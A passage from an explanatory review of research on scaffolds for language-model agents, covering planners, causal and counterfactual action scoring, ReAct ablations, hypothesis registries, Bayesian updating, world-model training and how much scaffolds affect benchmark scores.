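| Blocksworld, scrambled names | 33.3% | 100% | 97.0% | 97.3% |
| Logistics, scrambled names | 7.3% | 100% | 97.5% | 97.3% |

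Without a planner, GPT-5.4 averaged only 28%, far below the 77% of the smaller and older GPT-5-mini. This unexpected gap suggests that something about the test, perhaps how long the model reasoned, held GPT-5.4 back. GPT-5-mini's rise from 77% to 92% may better show how much a planner helps.

Translating problems into PDDL for a planner can also make results worse. On Sokoban puzzles with long corridors, Gemini 2.5 Flash solved 78% alone and 20% with the planner, and Gemini 3 Flash fell from 76% to 68%. The planner made little difference to GPT-5.4 on scheduling problems, which mostly involve satisfying constraints.

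The planner and validator can catch some errors in the description itself. *Toward Secure and Reliable PDDL Formalization of Large Language Models* (2026) lists missing objects, inconsistent use of relations and incomplete initial facts. For instance, if the model omits the road from Paris to London, the planner finds no plan for the parcel, and this failure indicates that something is wrong. But *Towards a General Framework for HTN Modeling with LLMs* (2025) points out that a coherent description of the wrong task produces a plan without any warning.

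Suppose the model's description omits that driving to London removes the truck from Paris. Under that description, the truck is in both cities after the drive. The plan "drive to London, load in Paris, unload in London" passes every check because the validator uses the same faulty description. In reality, the truck would arrive empty. Because the effect is missing, the description doesn't show that driving threatens the loading step and so must come after it.

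A planner guarantees only that the plan follows from the description it is given. If a model writes that adding an index makes a web page fast, the planner will use that claim even if no one has checked the database.

### Scoring actions with a learned matrix

*CausalPlan* (Nguyen, Do et al., 2025) gives the agent a matrix of scores instead of a full description. The paper tests this method in Overcooked-AI, a game in which two players share a kitchen and earn 20 points for each onion soup they deliver.

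First, a program learns from recorded games to predict each action from the current state and the previous action. It learns a score between 0 and 1 for every possible link, with a penalty that discourages unnecessary links. In one kitchen, the link from "pick up onion" to "put onion in pot" scored 0.6, and the link from "pick up onion" to "fill dish with soup" scored 0. The link from the pot holding two onions to putting in another scored 0.9.

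During play, the language model proposes several actions, each with a probability p. The program adds up the links from the previous action and the current facts to get a causal score c for each proposal, then combines the two:

blended score = γp + (1 − γ)c,

where γ sets the weight of the model's own preference. A standard function, softmax, turns the blended scores into probabilities, and the agent draws its action from them. If the model proposes nothing that the game allows, the agent takes the action with the highest causal score.

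Suppose the agent has picked up an onion and the pot holds two. The model assigns probabilities of 0.3 to adding the onion and 0.7 to filling a dish, which is impossible because the soup isn't ready. The causal scores are 0.6 + 0.9 = 1.5 for the onion and, if no other fact favours it, 0 for the dish. With γ = 0.5, the blended scores are 0.9 and 0.35, and the chance of adding the onion rises from 30% to 63%. Filling a dish still has a 37% chance, so the matrix shifts the probabilities without ruling out any action.

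The method raised game scores by 29% for Qwen 14B and 22% for Llama 70B. In one kitchen, Llama 8B averaged 121 points with the same prompts but no matrix, 141 with the blended scores and 151 with the fallback as well. Nguyen and colleagues didn't test any large proprietary models.

These scores are only loosely causal, because the matrix captures what leads the recorded players to choose an action, which can differ from what the action does. If those players always wandered to the counter before serving, the matrix could give that detour a high score. An agent that follows the matrix may then be like the one that restarts a server only at night because every script it has seen does so.

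### Asking what would have happened otherwise

In *Counterfactual Planning for Generalizable Agents' Actions*, Fu, Ding and colleagues compare each action with its alternatives. Their agent runs on Qwen2.5-72B and plays Crafter, a survival game whose 22 achievements involve gathering materials, making tools and fighting.

Before each action, the model lists the things in view that matter to the current task and draws arrows from causes to effects. If the task is to defeat a skeleton, one arrow runs from the skeleton to the player's health. The agent then chooses its action with this graph in its prompt.

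A second component copies the game and tries three alternatives in the copy: waiting, doing the opposite (such as going right instead of left) and taking a random valid action. If the chosen action earns reward r and an alternative earns r′, then

What-If-Not score = average of σ(r − r′) over the three alternatives,

where σ is the S-shaped function from item response theory, with σ(0) = 0.5. An action that earns 1 when every alternative earns 0 scores 0.73. If the score is 0.5 or less, the model sees the comparison and chooses again.

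After a million steps of play, the agent scored 20.4% overall across the achievements. It scored 17.8% without the comparison, 16.4% without the graph and 15.6% without either. An earlier method that used fixed causal knowledge scored 18.9%, and human experts scored 50.5%.

The comparison resembles the formula for an action's contribution, but it includes only immediate rewards. Walking towards distant coal earns no more than waiting, so it scores 0.5 and the agent has to reconsider a good step. The method also needs a copy of the world, which a developer can often make for a website but not for a customer who has already received an email.

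### Does writing down a thought help?

The best-known procedural change is ReAct, in which the model writes thoughts between its actions. Its inventors reported in 2022 that this improved planning. In *Do Think Tags Really Help LLMs Plan?*, Bhambri, Verma and Kambhampati (2025) used models that are now obsolete to look for the source of the improvement.

The original prompt for ALFWorld, the simulated household, included two solved examples of the same kind of task the agent faced. The researchers removed the thoughts from the examples, replaced them with a placebo (advice to take a deep breath and work step by step), or kept them but took both examples from a different kind of task.

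| Model | No thoughts | ReAct | Placebo thoughts | ReAct, examples of another task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 34.3% | 27.6% | 30.0% | 1.6% |
| GPT-3.5 Instruct | 44.0% | 50.7% | 41.0% | 5.2% |
| GPT-4 | 70.0% | 26.7% | 36.6% | 3.3% |
| Claude Opus | 43.3% | 56.6% | 30.0% | 6.6% |

Only changing the examples ruined every model's performance. The tasks share most of their actions, so an agent that understood the household should have coped. Bhambri and colleagues conclude that the models were largely imitating similar examples. They also argue that the content of the thoughts hardly mattered, but Claude Opus's success rate fell by almost half with the placebo. GPT-4 and Claude Opus attempted only 60 tasks each, so their figures are rough.

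These results are weak evidence about current models, which learn to reason during training and often need no examples. The placebo is still a useful control for any new procedure, since extra text or computing time alone might produce the same gain.

### Tying beliefs to evidence

The Hypothesis Evolution Protocol, from *Toward Auditable AI Scientists*, makes an agent record why it changes its mind. The agent keeps its hypotheses in a registry with strict rules:

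1. When the agent proposes a hypothesis, it states a testable prediction and the probability that the hypothesis is true.
2. After a test, it attaches the result to the hypothesis as supporting, opposing or inconclusive evidence, and states a new probability.
3. If the evidence is a simulation or an analysis, the registry changes the probability only when the agent certifies that the method and the result were sound.
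4. The agent can declare a hypothesis supported only at a probability of 0.8 or more, and refuted only at 0.2 or less. It shelves hypotheses that it can't test further.

The agent can refine or combine hypotheses only after it has attached evidence to them or reached a verdict. The log keeps everything, so a reader can follow a failed idea from start to finish. In a study of crystal structures, the agent gave one textbook explanation a probability of 0.50, then lowered it to 0.14 after tests. The agent proposed a refined version at 0.58, which fell to 0.18, and then looked for a different explanation.

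The researchers compared this agent with a planning-style agent that also ran on GPT-5.5 and had the same computational tools, running each three times. The planning-style agent spent 83% of its classified steps on tests and none on belief updates. The agent with the protocol moved straight from a piece of evidence to a belief update 78% of the time.

That contrast is partly a result of how belief updates were counted. Each change of probability in the registry counts as one, and the planning-style agent had no registry. The comparison is also about how the agents worked, not whose conclusions were more accurate.

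The agent also certifies its own evidence, so its checks may be lenient. Every hypothesis that started with confidence above 0.7 ended up supported. The researchers say this could be because the agent was confident only when it should have been, or because it didn't test the hypotheses it favoured hard enough. They suggest that a program or a separate auditor could check the evidence.

Weaker models made less use of the protocol. On average, GPT-5.5 proposed 14.7 hypotheses per run, while GPT-4.1 proposed only 4. In one run, GPT-4.1 did its calculations but never attached the results to any hypothesis.

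### Can models already update their beliefs?

Filbry, Melo and Gal (2026), in *From Prompts to Posteriors*, question whether capable models need such scaffolds. They compare a model's stated probabilities with those from Bayes' rule, which multiplies each hypothesis's probability by how strongly it predicted the result and then rescales the answers to add up to 1. Suppose an agent gives a 0.6 chance to a slow query and 0.4 to oversized images, and a measurement that is right 80% of the time points to the images. The probability of the query should fall to

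(0.6 × 0.2) / (0.6 × 0.2 + 0.4 × 0.8) = 0.27.

Models generally broke the rule when they answered without reasoning, but modern reasoning models calculated exact answers and stayed consistent over ten or more results. When they could run code, they also closely approximated answers that have no exact formula.

In one of the tests, models classify invented proteins using invented experiments, so they can't recall the answers. They are also given starting probabilities and told to update them. The test is a good measure of whether a model can update, but a poor measure of whether an agent will do so unprompted or when the evidence contradicts something familiar. Zhang and Li's agents usually followed reversed evidence when the genes had meaningless codes, but did so much less often when the genes had their real names. A registry may therefore be more useful for making an agent reconsider than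 for helping it with the arithmetic. Running the gene questions with and without a registry would test this.

### Training a model to predict what its actions do

Reinforcement learning usually rewards an agent for completing a task, so a run that succeeds by luck gets the same reward as a careful one. An alternative is to reward the agent for correctly predicting the results of actions.

*Reinforcement World Model Learning for LLM-based Agents* (2026) does this with recordings of a model's own actions. The model sees the history and the next action, reasons about what will happen and describes the result. A program then compares the meaning of the description with what really happened, and gives a reward of 1 if they are close enough and 0 otherwise. This stage needs no expert examples and no information about whether the task succeeded. The researchers trained Qwen2.5-7B this way for ALFWorld,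 with or without ordinary task rewards afterwards:

| Training | Success in familiar rooms | Success in unfamiliar rooms |
|---|---|---|
| None | 16.2% | 6.8% |
| Prediction only | 34.4% | 29.2% |
| Task rewards only | 82.1% | 79.2% |
| Prediction, then task rewards | 86.7% | 90.1% |

Training the model to predict results made its practice at the tasks more effective, especially in unfamiliar rooms, but did not replace that practice. However, when the researchers trained the model to reproduce the exact wording of each result, its overall success fell to 2.8%.

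*Qwen-AgentWorld* (2026) applies a similar method to a larger model, with 35 billion parameters. The model learned to predict the next observation in settings such as command lines and web searches, without using any tools itself. It then improved on all seven agent benchmarks, including three from areas that this training had left out. Its scores on those three rose from 53.6 to 64.9, 39.8 to 49.4 and 62.3 to 71.3.

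One task shows how better prediction can change a plan. The agent had to set up a mailing list, but the mail server rejected the list's address as unknown. Before training, the model predicted that a new routing rule would be enough, and it kept changing routing settings until time ran out. After training, it correctly predicted that the server would reject unknown addresses before applying the routing rules. It added the address to the list of known recipients, and the mail went through.

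After the extra training, the share of the model's explicit predictions that came true across similar command-line tasks rose from 69.9% to 78.3%. This is consistent with the model acting better because it predicted better. But the only comparison is with the same model before that training, so part of the gain might come from more practice at reasoning of any kind.

The Qwen team also used a model of this kind to simulate a search engine for an invented world. An agent trained there couldn't answer from memory, and the simulated search results were designed not to give the full answer. The agent learned to open more pages per task (4, up from 2.5), while an agent trained on a live search engine came to open fewer (1.5, down from 2.5). On real searches, the first agent scored 50.3 and the second 45.6, so training can encourage an agent to gather evidence if guessing doesn't work.

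*Optimizing Agentic Reasoning with Retrieval via Synthetic Semantic Information Gain Reward* (2026) proposes a more direct approach, which is to reward searches that reduce the agent's uncertainty. Its derivation assumes that new evidence outweighs the model's earlier bias, but this often failed to happen with the familiar genes.

It is too early to say how widely such training transfers. *Can RL Improve Generalization of LLM Agents?* (2026) notes that researchers test most agents trained by reinforcement learning on tasks much like their training tasks. The ALFWorld test changed only the rooms, but the Qwen team's gains extended to areas outside the training. Both studies mostly measured task success, and a model can complete more tasks while still taking unnecessary steps.

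### Do scaffolds matter?

Ríos-García and colleagues attributed only 1.5% of the explained variation in success to the scaffold. The scaffold appears to matter much more in other comparisons. According to *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness* (2026), switching from a specialised coding scaffold to a general one cut Claude Sonnet 4.5's score from 68% to 34% and GPT-5's from 46% to 12%. In *The Double Measurement Confound in Agent Benchmarks* (2026), GPT-4o completed 67% of customer-service tasks with one scaffold and 40% with another. ReAct was the worst of four scaffolds for all three models in that study, though each pairing of model and scaffold covered only 15 tasks.

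These results are compatible because the share of variation due to the scaffold depends on which scaffolds and models a study includes. In an invented example, two models score 40% and 80% in one scaffold and 42% and 82% in a second, so the scaffold accounts for about 0.25% of the variation. If the second scaffold instead hid test results from the models, and they scored 20% and 60%, the scaffold's share would rise to 20%, even with the same models and tasks. The 1.5% figure came from two very similar scaffolds, so a small share is unsurprising.

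*Agent Evaluation Reliability* (2026) also finds that how well particular scaffolds suit particular models accounts for only roughly 1% of the variation across several leaderboards. That figure excludes a scaffold's overall effect, which is hard to estimate from leaderboards because most scaffolds appear in only one benchmark.

Stronger models might need less help. *From Question Answering to Task Completion* (2026) reports that Claude 3.5 Sonnet's scores on software repair ranged from 33.6% to 53.6% across scaffolds, while those of Claude Opus 4 and 4.5 ranged only from 73.2% to 77.6%. Elaborate scaffolds weren't reliably better than simple ones. But the large losses by Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5 show that an unsuitable scaffold can still cripple a capable model, and some of the newest models gain a great deal from the right one:

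| What the scaffold adds | Model | Task | Without it | With it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exact search by a planner | GPT-5.4 | PlanBench | 28% | 98% |
| Exact search by a planner | Gemini 3 Flash | PlanBench | 98% | 98% |
| State tracking and hazard reminders | GPT-5.4 | simulated kitchen | 13% | 54% |
| Guided experiments and feedback | GPT-4o | hidden equations | 16% | 20% |
| Memory of earlier reasoning | GPT-6.2 Astra | ARC-AGI-3 games | 70% | 100% |

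(GPT-5.4 also reasoned for longer in the kitchen when it had the reminders.)

These results suggest that a scaffold helps when it supplies something the model lacks for the task, such as an exact search, a memory, a relevant warning or a reliable check. Gemini 3 Flash gained nothing from a planner because it could already solve the problems. GPT-6.2 Astra, a much stronger model, still gained from a better memory because even a skilled model can't recover notes the scaffold has discarded. Instructions about how to reason have a less certain effect because the model still has to carry them out. For example, GPT-4o gained little from being guided through its experiments.

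A fairer test would run every model in every scaffold several times. *MedicalHarness* (2026) uses this design for medical tasks to separate the effects of the model, the scaffold, how well the two suit each other, and luck. The same design could compare how often agents take unnecessary steps or act without evidence.
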